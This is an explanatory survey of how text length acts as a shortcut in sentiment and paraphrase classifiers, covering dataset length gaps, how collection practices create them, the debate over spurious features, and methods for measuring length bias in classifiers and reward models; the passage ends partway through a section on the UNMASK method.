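# Text length as a shortcut in sentiment and paraphrase classification, and how fine-tuning changes it

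## Length as a shortcut in text classification

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, for example product reviews into positive and negative. Programs learn to do this from examples, but they can learn something other than the task. Suppose most of the positive reviews in the examples are short and most of the negative ones are long. A program can then score well just by labeling short reviews positive. It would also label the complaint "Broke in two days. Avoid." positive, because it is only five words long.

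Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, deliberately made a classifier rely on length. They trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on Amazon reviews, keeping only positive reviews shorter than 92 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and negative reviews longer than that. They then tested it on long positive reviews and short negative ones, and it got every one wrong. A second copy of RoBERTa, trained on the unfiltered reviews, classified 94.1% of the same test reviews correctly, so the reviews themselves were not hard.

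Real datasets are rarely that lopsided. Baillargeon and Lamontagne say they seldom see the problem in public data; they encountered it in insurance files, where costly claims and ordinary ones differ in length. The effect of milder differences on a model is less obvious. A model may also link length to a label before fine-tuning, which can then strengthen, reverse or preserve the link.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

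A labelled dataset is a collection of texts, each paired with the answer a program should give, called its label. Texts with the same label form a class. For example, one entry in the Amazon data is a review titled "Great CD", in which a fan praises a singer, and its label is 1, for positive. A classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label.

Researchers usually split a dataset in two, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy, the share of right answers, on the other. This helps detect a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but it is a poor way to detect one that relies on the length rule. Haroon (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Mislead* that relying on a surface feature equally present in both parts does not lower a classifier's accuracy until it is tested on data from another source.

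Most of the classifiers discussed here start as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. One way to get labels from it is prompting, in which the user writes a request containing the review and reads the label from the model's continuation. The prompt can include a few examples with their labels. Schoch and Ji (2025) stress in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* that these examples do not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

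Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples. The training program compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. At a rank of 64, *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, so together they hold only 384,000 numbers.

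In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate LoRA on each of several datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B, a base model with about three billion parameters. They then tested every resulting model on all the datasets. The source dataset supplies the fine-tuning examples, and the target dataset supplies the test. The two can be the same, but surprising results tend to occur when they differ.

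### The review and paraphrase datasets

IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Stanford describes the reviews as "highly polar", so few are lukewarm.

"Amazon reviews" can mean either of two datasets. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built both from one pool of about 35 million reviews. In the polarity version, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Amazon Review Polarity*, one and two stars count as negative, four and five count as positive, and three-star reviews are excluded. In the five-star version, the label is the exact number of stars, which is far harder to predict. One network in the 2015 paper had an error rate of about 5% on polarity and about 40% on stars. Baillargeon and Lamontagne used the polarity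 version, whereas Krishna and colleagues used a five-star set, so a result about length from one study may not hold for the other's data. Yelp reviews of local businesses also come in a two-class and a five-star version from the same 2015 paper.

*flipkart_sentiment_analysis*, a dataset shared by the user KayEe on the model and data site Hugging Face, contains about 180,000 labelled entries from the Indian online shop Flipkart. Krishna and colleagues report that 81.2% are positive, 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral. A constant predictor, a model that gives almost every input the same label, would therefore reach about 81% accuracy by always answering "positive", compared with 50% on IMDB.

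The other two datasets consist of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether both sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs holds about 400,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora. The Center for Data Innovation gives as an example "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a wordier version of the same question. The first has 7 words and the second 17, so "length" could mean the pair's total of 24 words or the difference of 10 words between the two questions. A model could use either.

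*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is related to the Quora set but was designed to be harder. Its pairs share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". One program swapped words within real sentences, which mostly yields pairs with different meanings. Another translated sentences into German and back, which mostly yields paraphrases. Human raters then judged the results. Zhang and colleagues report that 44.2% of the pairs in the Wikipedia part are paraphrases, though Krishna and colleagues list PAWS as evenly split. Because a swapped sentence initially has exactly the same words as its partner, the two are nearly the same length.

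### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

PAWS was created because models were relying on shared words to identify paraphrases. BERT, a widely used language model, scored over 90% on Quora pairs after fine-tuning on them, but only 33% on PAWS pairs from the same site. In the Quora data, sentences with nearly the same words usually do mean the same thing, so the model had learned to treat shared words as sufficient. Word overlap was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Sentiment data have shortcuts too. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) describes beer reviews in which casual wording goes with high ratings and formal wording with low ones, because professional critics write more formally and rate more harshly.

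The statistical link between such a feature and the label is a spurious correlation. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trace such correlations to three mechanisms, any of which could link length to the label. The label may produce the feature, as when dissatisfaction leads people to write more. A common cause may produce both, as with the beer critics, whose profession affects their prose and their scores. Or selection may create the link, when the rule for admitting texts to the dataset favours some combinations of feature and label.

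A shortcut can carry real information. If unhappy customers on a site write longer reviews, length is evidence about the rating, including for new reviews from that site. It becomes misleading when the relation changes. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that penalises reliance on unstable features, mostly using shortcuts they had planted in the text. The method was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training where the shortcut still worked, and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate where they had reversed it. A model that uses length may be more accurate on new examples from its own dataset but much less accurate on other datasets.

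### Early findings on length

Researchers first documented length cues in other kinds of data. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) studied a test in which a program reads four sentences of a story and chooses between a sensible ending and an incoherent one, both written by paid workers. The sensible endings were only slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47. A classifier that looked only at the style of the endings chose correctly 72.4% of the time. Length was one of its features, but short strings of characters accounted for nearly all of its accuracy. Cai and colleagues found more direct evidence the same year. According to Schoch and Ji, they beat chance on this test by picking the longer ending.

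The clearer case came a year later, from natural language inference, where a program decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. They suspected that workers had often written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Consistent with this, every word also appeared in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others. In MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, length was a weaker cue.

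Dataset makers now sometimes check for length shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces inference data about Southeast Asian cultures, reports the score of a rule that uses only length rank, answering "entailment" for the longest hypotheses and "neutral" for the shortest. The rule got 51% right before the data was filtered and 39% afterwards, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three labels. On a harder split it still got 54%, which the paper attributes to a surplus of entailment labels. This rule is the opposite of the one that works for SNLI, where entailed hypotheses were the short ones, so a model that applied the SNLI shortcut to this dataset would do worse.

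### Correlation, bias and reliance

Three different claims hide in the statement that a classifier "uses length", and each needs its own evidence.

A dataset has a *length correlation* when its classes differ in how long their texts are. Counting words is enough to establish this, without using a model. One way to express it is length overlap, which runs from 0% when the classes have no lengths in common to 100% when their length distributions are identical.

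*Length bias* is a model's tendency to favour one label for short texts and another for long ones, beyond what the content warrants. Errors that vary with length can be a symptom of this bias but do not prove it, since a four-word review may simply give a model little to go on. The model is biased if its mistakes lean towards one label. If it mistakes good reviews for bad ones as often as the reverse, it is only unreliable on short texts. Length bias can appear even when the classes in the test data are fairly similar in length, as in IMDB, where Krishna and colleagues report that their base model leaned towards "positive" for shorter reviews.

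*Length reliance* means that changing only the length of a text causes the model's answer to change. A model can be biased without relying on length. For example, if short negative reviews tend to be sarcastic and the model is bad at sarcasm, it would call many of them positive, and would still do so if they were padded.

Haroon's study of Urdu fake news gives only indirect evidence of length bias. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on a corpus in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon then tested the model on a second corpus, where half the articles are fake and both classes average 160 to 170 words. The model called 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. Haroon concludes that it had learned that long means fake, which is plausible because nearly everything in the second corpus is long by the standards of the first. But the second corpus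 also has more cricket and entertainment and less geopolitics, and a model that had learned to associate some style or subject with fake news might have failed in the same way. And because the model answered "fake" 99.7% of the time, its answers to short and long articles could not differ much.

The trimmed set of Amazon reviews comes closer to showing that the model relies on length, because a model that used the words would not be expected to misclassify every long positive review. But even this test did not change the length of individual reviews, which is hard to do in isolation because cutting a review also removes some of its content.

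## Why length differs between classes in review and paraphrase datasets

Negative reviews are longer than positive ones in most collections of customer reviews. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (Aithal and Tan, 2021) compared the lengths of positive and negative reviews in ten English datasets, including restaurant reviews from Yelp, hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, reviews of five categories of Amazon products, and referees' reports on scientific papers. Negative reviews were longer on average in eight of the ten, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The exceptions were IMDB and Amazon's luxury beauty products. *Cross-Domain Consumer Review Analysis* (2022) also reports longer negative reviews in every dataset it covers except IMDB, where positive reviews are longer.

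The size of the gap is harder to pin down, because researchers often plot lengths by class without giving the numbers.

| Dataset | Longer class | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive, according to Aithal and Tan | No figure; Krishna and colleagues describe the lengths as more uniform than Flipkart's |
| Amazon polarity | Negative | 92% length overlap (Baillargeon and Lamontagne) |
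| Amazon five-star | Not reported | No figure |
| Yelp polarity | Negative | 87 or 88% length overlap (Baillargeon and Lamontagne give both) |
| Flipkart | Negative | No figure; Krishna and colleagues plot the curves |
| PAWS | Not reported | No figure |

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also looked for the best cut-off for a classifier that uses only a review's length. For Amazon it was 92 tokens, the same point at which they had split their training reviews, and for Yelp it was 127, with longer reviews counted as negative. With overlaps near 90%, even the best cut-off does only slightly better than random guessing.

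The overlap figures may be a little too high because Baillargeon and Lamontagne cut longer reviews to 512 tokens, the most RoBERTa accepts. Complaints of 600 and 2,000 tokens then count as equally long, and the cut reviews produce a spike at the right-hand end of their Yelp chart. Treating different lengths as the same can raise the overlap between two classes but cannot lower it. Any further difference in length between the full reviews would not affect a model that reads only the cut versions.

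### Why complaints run longer

The difference in length between negative and positive reviews looks large when averaged by star rating. *Understanding the Impact of Culture in Assessing Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2023) reports that one-star hotel reviews in English average 51 words and five-star reviews average 30. In Arabic, the averages are 28 and 18.

Averages can differ a lot even when most reviews in the two classes are about equally long, since a few very long complaints are enough to raise the mean. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of Chinese reviews, reports a better measure of how closely length follows the rating, a rank correlation of −0.12. On this scale, 0 means no consistent trend and −1 means that a lower rating always goes with a longer text. Squaring the correlation shows that one ranking accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the other,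 so the trend is real but of little help in guessing the rating of any one review.

*Cross-Domain Consumer Review Analysis* attributes the trend to unhappy customers being more expressive. Aithal and Tan found that sentences in positive and negative reviews are about equally long, so unhappy customers must be writing more sentences. This is consistent with dissatisfied guests having a series of events to describe and satisfied guests having little to report, but neither study tested that explanation.

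Another possibility is that strong opinions of either kind may produce shorter reviews, with the longest ones in the middle of the scale. The hotel data don't fit this pattern, because one-star reviews there are much longer than five-star ones. English book reviews fit it better, since their median length is highest at four stars and lower at both extremes.

Arabic five-star book reviews are longer than one-star ones, just as positive reviews are longer than negative ones on IMDB. *Cross-Domain Consumer Review Analysis* suggests that IMDB's reviewers are more eloquent because they are art enthusiasts, but this does not explain much, since eloquent people should also write longer negative reviews. The kind of product may matter more, because someone who recommends a novel or a film usually has to describe it, while someone who recommends a phone charger can just write that it works. Luxury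 beauty products do not obviously fit this explanation, but the data for them include fewer than 5,000 negative reviews.

The 92% overlap for Amazon polarity is an average over very different kinds of goods. If the direction of the link between length and label depends on the product, the link could be stronger in some categories than this average suggests, and reversed in others.

### How collection changes the lengths

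A website can create a correlation between review length and sentiment through the way it asks for reviews, even if no customer writes differently. The clearest evidence comes from Steam, a large store for PC games, which in October 2019 began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Daily reviews roughly quadrupled, from 17,000 to 70,000. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, and estimated that about 96 to 97% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 81 to 88% of reviews written at two to three hours. The extra reviews were also shorter, with 71% of those in English under 50 characters, compared with 45% just before the mark.

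Chen and colleagues do not report length by rating, but so few of the extra reviews were negative that nearly all the short ones among them must have been positive. A dataset drawn from Steam after the change would therefore contain many more short positive texts than one drawn before it.

*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) found a similar pattern when retailers began emailing customers to request reviews. Average review length fell, while the length of unprompted reviews on the website did not change. The emails apparently brought in new reviewers who wrote less. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Gao and others of hotels that joined TripAdvisor's programme for requesting reviews. The hotels' reviews became 16.9% shorter, and their average rating rose by 0.15 stars.

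This is a selection effect, whereas when an angry customer writes at length, the sentiment itself affects the length. Both make negative reviews longer than positive ones, so word counts are not enough to distinguish them. It is unknown how much requests for reviews contributed to the gap in the Amazon and Yelp datasets.

### Length in PAWS

Programs generated most of the variation in PAWS, so customers' moods cannot explain a correlation between length and class in that dataset. Any such correlation would depend on how Zhang and colleagues built the pairs.

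They started by swapping words within real sentences. A program tagged each word by type, such as adjective or place name, then refilled each position with a word or phrase of the same type from the same sentence. This is how the two place names in the flights example can switch positions. The program had to use every word exactly once, so the length stayed the same. It kept the result only if a language model rated it nearly as plausible as the original, and only about 3% of candidates passed.

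Human raters then checked the new sentences for grammar and corrected about 15% of those from Wikipedia and 22% of those from Quora. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple", but they may have left a few pairs with slightly different lengths. Raters also gave five judgements per pair on whether the two sentences meant the same thing. They judged 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs and 67% of the swapped Quora pairs not to be paraphrases.

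To get more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues back-translated the Wikipedia sentences. One program produced the five best German translations of each sentence, and another translated each of these back into English in five ways. Back-translation can change a sentence's length, for example by turning a two-word phrase into one word. But they kept only results whose counts of each word had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. For a sentence of 20 different words, that allows at most four additional words or three missing ones. Raters judged 94.9% of the 26,897 back-translated pairs to be paraphrases.

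If Zhang and colleagues had pooled the two kinds of pairs, the length difference within a pair would have been a cue to its label. Pairs of equal length would mostly have been swaps, and so not paraphrases, while pairs of unequal length would nearly all have been back-translations, and so paraphrases. A model trained on such data would learn the opposite of the pattern in ordinary Quora pairs. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models* that Quora pairs with a larger length difference are less likely to be paraphrases.

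However, Zhang and colleagues also combined swapping with back-translation. When a sentence had a swapped version with a different meaning and a back-translation with the same meaning, they paired those two versions and labelled the pair "not a paraphrase". These pairs can differ in length as much as the back-translated paraphrases do, so they weaken the length cue. Pairs of identical sentences, which count as paraphrases, also weaken it. These arose when raters checking grammar "corrected" a swapped sentence back into the original, and they make up about 8% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed them from the development and test sets.

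The Wikipedia part of PAWS may therefore contain a length cue, but it is probably weak. In the Quora part, which contains only swaps, the two sentences in a pair should be almost the same length for both labels. There is no obvious reason for a pair's total length to vary with the label in either part, but nobody appears to have published the lengths by class that would confirm this.

The finished Wikipedia part has 49,401 training pairs, 8,000 development pairs and 8,000 test pairs. Across all three sets, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, but Zhang and colleagues don't give separate shares for training and test. The Quora part has 11,988 training pairs, 677 development pairs and no test set, and 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases. In an extra training set of 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs, only 9.6% are paraphrases.

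The even split that Krishna and colleagues list for PAWS does not fit their results. Two of their models scored 44.55% on PAWS, and a third scored 55.45%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the first two models always gave one answer and the third always gave the other. Their test sample therefore probably had about 44.55% paraphrases, close to the share that Zhang and colleagues report.

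### Whether length is spurious

Researchers disagree about whether a cue like length is a flaw in the data. *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2022) uses length as its first example of a spurious feature, one that "should not provide sentiment information". It defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the label within a restricted domain, such as the reviews on one site, but has no causal link to the label and does not predict it across the task as a whole.

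Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, go further. They argue that when a task is meant to require understanding language, no simple feature should carry any information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means

*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ.

One of Gardner and colleagues' examples is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. If a model can score well by relying on it, the test does not measure whether the model understands the review. Gardner and colleagues mostly treat single words as the simple features and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but length seems simple enough to count as one too.

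They also describe how biased collection produces such cues. In their model, applied to length, long reviews are initially equally likely to be positive or negative. The collector discards each long positive review with probability *r* and draws another review instead. Negative reviews then make up 1/(2 − *r*) of the long ones, which is about 56% if *r* is 0.2 and two thirds if *r* is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to half.

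A larger dataset makes small imbalances detectable. Amazon polarity has 3.6 million training reviews. If half of them count as long and 50.2% of the long ones are negative, that share is about five standard errors from an even split. Judged by statistical significance, almost any large review dataset has a length artifact, including many in which length would hardly help a classifier.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that whether a feature is informative should be separated from whether the label is invariant to it. A feature is informative if it changes the odds of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if it stays the same when only that feature is changed. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy"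 changes it. Gardner and colleagues would treat both "pizza" and "amazing" as spurious cues, while Eisenstein would worry mainly about "pizza".

Length behaves like "pizza" on this test, since a positive review stays positive after three sentences about the delivery van are added. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives a more formal version of the test. It defines a feature's *probability of necessity* as the chance that changing the feature would change a text's label, and its *probability of sufficiency* as the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. "Not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency. A director's name is low on both. The paper mentions text length as a possible feature without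 analysing it, but length should also be low on both, because lengthening or shortening a review does not reverse its sentiment unless the cuts remove the opinion itself.

That would make length plainly spurious if the label depended on the text, as it does when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is positive. But on Amazon and Yelp the label is the star rating that the customer chose, and the customer's opinion shaped the text. Eisenstein notes that in such cases one should ask whether the text would change if the label did. Its length probably would, since a guest who had a bad stay would probably have written less after a good one. Length has no effect on the opinion, but it is partly an effect of the opinion and so can be good evidence of it. Length may therefore not meet Liusie and colleagues' condition that a spurious feature predicts nothing across the whole task.

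Gardner and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a cue like "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to it if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of a sentiment dataset.

Length is not a very good cue even when accuracy is the only goal. The classes overlap heavily in length, and the words of a review usually indicate the customer's opinion more directly than the number of words does. The direction of the cue also differs between hotel and film reviews, and a site can strengthen the cue by emailing its customers. Eisenstein expects correlations of this kind to change between domains, whereas the meaning of a word like "delicious" rarely changes.

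The argument that length is real evidence also applies to some paraphrase data. When one Quora question is much longer than the other, it is often more specific, so the difference in length is some evidence that their meanings differ. In PAWS, any link between length and meaning would come from the programs that made the pairs, so neither side of the argument would have a reason to defend relying on it.

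## How a length bias is measured

One way to measure a length correlation is to find how accurately a classifier could label each text from its length alone. With two equally common classes, accuracy near 50% means length is almost useless as a cue, while accuracy near 100% means a model could label almost every text correctly by counting words.

### The best accuracy from length alone

Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive and half are negative. Let *p*(ℓ) be the share of positive reviews that have length ℓ, and *q*(ℓ) the share of negative ones. Positive reviews of that length then make up *p*(ℓ)/2 of the whole dataset, and negative ones *q*(ℓ)/2. A classifier that sees only length has to give all of them the same label, so the best it can do is choose the more common label and get the other reviews wrong. Its share of mistakes at that length is the smaller of *p*(ℓ)/2 and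 *q*(ℓ)/2. Adding these up over all lengths gives half of *S*, the area that the two length distributions share:

best accuracy = 1 − ½ Σ min(*p*(ℓ), *q*(ℓ)) = 1 − *S*/2.

The best possible accuracy is 54% if the distributions share 92% of their area, 75% if they share 50%, and 100% if they share nothing. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) proves a general version of this result that also applies to features other than length.

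The formula can be checked on the Amazon and Yelp reviews. Baillargeon and Lamontagne report overlaps of 92% for Amazon and 87 or 88% for Yelp, which by the formula imply best accuracies of 54% and about 56%. The RoBERTa models they had trained to rely on length scored 53.4% on the unmodified Amazon test set and 56.0% on the unmodified Yelp one.

Those models in effect used a single cut-off, which is enough only if the two length curves cross once. If very short and very long reviews were mostly positive and medium ones mostly negative, a classifier would need two cut-offs to reach the best accuracy. In paraphrase data, the total length of a pair and the difference in length between its two texts need separate calculations, because one can help predict the label when the other does not.

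The formula works only if "overlap" means the shared area. *How do my distributions differ?* defines its overlapping index this way, but *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* mentions several other measures built on the same idea, including Cohen's *U* and Huberty's *I*. Dividing the shared area by the total area the two curves cover, counting the shared part once, turns an overlap of 50% into 33%. Others report the total variation distance, which is 1 minus the shared area. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the formula in that form.

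Baillargeon and Lamontagne do not define their percentages precisely. Their 92% is unlikely to be the share of reviews whose length occurs in both classes, since nearly every length does, which would put the figure close to 100%. The good match with the formula also suggests that they measured the shared area. What they measured in their trimmed datasets is less clear. They describe one version of the Yelp data as having 50% of its examples "overlap in sequence length", which could mean either measure.

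When one class is larger than the other, each curve has to be multiplied by its class's share of the data before the two are compared. Flipkart has nearly six positive reviews for every negative one, so a length-only classifier should predict "negative" only at lengths that are at least about six times as common among negative reviews as among positive ones. If no such lengths exist, it can do no better than a constant predictor, even if negative reviews are clearly longer than positive ones.

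Small datasets make the correlation look stronger than it is, because random gaps in the two distributions reduce the area they share. *How do my distributions differ?* accounts for this with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels many times, recalculate the overlap after each shuffle, and count how often the overlap is as low as in the real data.

### Errors by class and length

The best accuracy from length alone indicates how much a model could gain from using length, but measuring a model's bias requires looking at its answers. Schoch and Ji sort the test texts by length, divide them into six bins of equal size, and calculate the accuracy for each class within each bin. They count words with one standard program instead of using each model's own tokens, so that the bins are the same for every model. The models they test include some fine-tuned with LoRA on 200 examples, and the test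 data include the English part of PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. For comparison, they also fine-tune the models on randomly chosen examples.

The invented example below shows why the accuracy must be separated by class. Two models classify 1,000 reviews, 250 of each kind.

| Correct answers out of 250 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short positive reviews | 240 | 200 |
| Long positive reviews | 200 | 240 |
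| Short negative reviews | 200 | 200 |
| Long negative reviews | 240 | 240 |

Both models are right 88% of the time, but only Model A has a length bias. It calls 58% of the short reviews positive and only 42% of the long ones, while Model B calls exactly half the reviews positive at either length. Accuracy that isn't separated by class would suggest that Model B has the length problem, because Model A scores 88% at both lengths while Model B scores 80% on short reviews and 96% on long ones. That gap shows only that Model B is less reliable on short texts.

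Another way to present the same results is to plot the lengths of the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, as Krishna and colleagues do for Llama 3.2. Here a false positive is a negative review that the model classified as positive. In the example, 50 of the 60 false positives are short for both models, so the lengths of the false positives can't distinguish the models. The lengths of the false negatives can, because 50 of Model A's 60 are long and 50 of Model B's 60 are short.

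A test for length bias should compare false positives with other negative reviews rather than with true positives. False positives are themselves negative reviews, so if negative reviews are longer than positive ones, false positives will tend to be longer than true positives even when the model's mistakes have nothing to do with length.

A regression that controls for the true label can express the bias as a single number. For Model A, the odds of the answer "positive" are one sixth as high for long reviews as for short ones, among both positive and negative reviews. For Model B, the odds are six times as high for long reviews as for short ones among positive reviews, but one sixth as high among negative reviews, so the overall effect of length is zero.

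*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a similar regression on reward models, which score possible answers when developers train a chatbot. On questions about utilitarianism, all five models favoured the longer of two answers, and ten extra tokens made an answer's odds of being preferred about two to four times as high. But the models' estimated accuracy on answers of equal length was within 0.03 of their ordinary accuracy, so a model can have a clear length bias that hardly affects its accuracy on a particular test.

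### Misleading patterns in the errors

A model that gives every review the same label can look biased or unbiased with respect to length, depending on how one presents its answers. Suppose a model calls every review positive, and 60% of the short reviews and 40% of the long ones really are positive. Its predictions don't vary with length, but its accuracy falls from 60% on short reviews to 40% on long ones, which looks like a length bias. Plots of its true and false positives by length have the same problem. Every positive review is a true positive and every negative review is a false positive, so the plots only show how length correlates with sentiment in the dataset.

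Separating the classes can have the opposite effect and hide a length bias. The constant predictor is now right on 100% of positive reviews and 0% of negative ones in every bin, so it looks perfectly unbiased even if it gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for short reviews and 0.60 for long ones. The labels don't show this difference because both probabilities are above one half. Comparing probabilities is therefore better than comparing labels for a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

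Long texts can also be harder to classify. A long review is more likely to mix praise with complaints, and if the model has an input limit, the verdict at the end may be cut off. A model that tends to answer "negative" in uncertain cases will therefore label too many long reviews negative. This is a length bias, but it is caused by mixed or missing evidence, and the model might classify a long, clear review correctly. A simple way to check for the effect of truncation is to leave out all texts that exceed the limit.

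Combining different groups of texts can also create a misleading correlation. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a score computed from a language model's internal activity. The model answered the same 60 questions under four sets of instructions, and the score had a correlation of −0.758 with length across all the answers. But the sets of instructions differed in wording, and the average length differed by a factor of about 38 between them. Within one set, the correlation with length was only −0.025, while the score still varied with whether an answer was unfair. Similarly, if phone chargers get short reviews and novels get long ones, and a model rates charger reviews too positively for some unrelated reason, it will seem to favour short texts.

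### Changing the length of a text

Even the test sets with matched and reversed lengths described in the next section compare different texts. Testing whether a model relies on length requires changing the length of a single text and comparing the model's answers before and after.

The most sensitive way to measure a length bias is to compare the probability of a label before and after changing the text's length. If neutral padding lowers the probability that a good hotel review is positive from 0.95 to 0.70, the label stays the same, so a count of changed labels would miss the effect. The two classes should again be kept separate. Padding may make every review less clear, which would lower the probability of "positive" for good reviews and raise it for bad ones, and these changes could cancel out in an average over both classes. If the model relies on length as a sign of a negative review,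 the probability of "positive" should fall in both classes.

Changing the length of a review also changes the amount of opinion in it, the density of that opinion, or both. Padding lowers the density without changing the amount, while adding praise at the same density increases the amount. A model that responds to the density of opinion words would therefore react to padding even if it did not associate long texts with complaints. Testing the model with both kinds of edit would help to distinguish sensitivity to density from a length bias.

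Researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text, which can change its style as well as its length. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models asked to improve arguments shortened them from an average of 2,116 characters to 1,779, but used longer words. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) addresses a related problem in search systems that seemed to favour machine-written passages. Those passages were also generally shorter than the human ones, so the systems might have been favouring short text. The paper therefore adds a longer machine-written version of each passage with the same meaning, which makes it possible to compare short and long passages that are both machine-written.

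*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a second rewrite to cancel out unintended changes made by the first. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, even when told to change only the property in question. To measure the effect of length on a long review, the researchers have GPT-4o shorten it and then lengthen the shortened version. They compare the scores that the model being tested gives these two rewrites, and ignore the original. Both rewrites have had their typing errors corrected, so the corrections no longer affect the result. For a short review, GPT-4o lengthens first and then shortens.

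This works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of length. The first condition is plausible for typing errors but less so for tone, because a program may add enthusiasm when it lengthens a review without removing any when it shortens one.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which had been trained to classify sentiment. They assembled 11 datasets of about 9,000 IMDB reviews each. In the first, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the link between length and sentiment became stronger, the difference between the average scores of long and short reviews grew. It would have grown even for a perfect classifier. For example, if 95% of the long reviews and 5% of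 the short ones are positive, a perfect classifier labels exactly those percentages positive, a difference of 90 percentage points.

The effect estimated with the double rewrite was close to zero in all 11 datasets. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero but fell as the correlation grew. DistilBERT therefore appears to have relied little, if at all, on length in these reviews. However, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the reviews "longer" or "shorter" without specifying by how much, and they dropped reviews if either version exceeded 512 tokens. A classifier might still react to larger changes in length, or to reviews longer than that.

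They also applied the method to several reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison had suggested. They conclude that the supposed length bias of reward models may mainly be an artefact of measurement. However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found significant length effects in all five reward models it tested. The study used school mathematics problems, where one can lengthen an answer and still check that it is correct. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words and the longer versions 477. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred each version to incorrect answers, which averaged 184 words.

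An older model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when that answer was long, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The two studies used mostly different models, and Fein and colleagues nearly tripled the length of the answers, which may explain why they found clearer effects. Their longer answers were also less dense, so the newer models may have been penalising repetition or needless detail more than length itself.

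### Automated tests with UNMASK

These experiments started from a suspicion about length. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead had a program look for possible shortcuts and then test each one by editing texts. GPT-4o read 5,000 examples from the inference dataset MultiNLI in small batches, without the labels, and proposed surface patterns that might predict the answer.

A language model proposed 625 patterns and had to write each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched its description. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.

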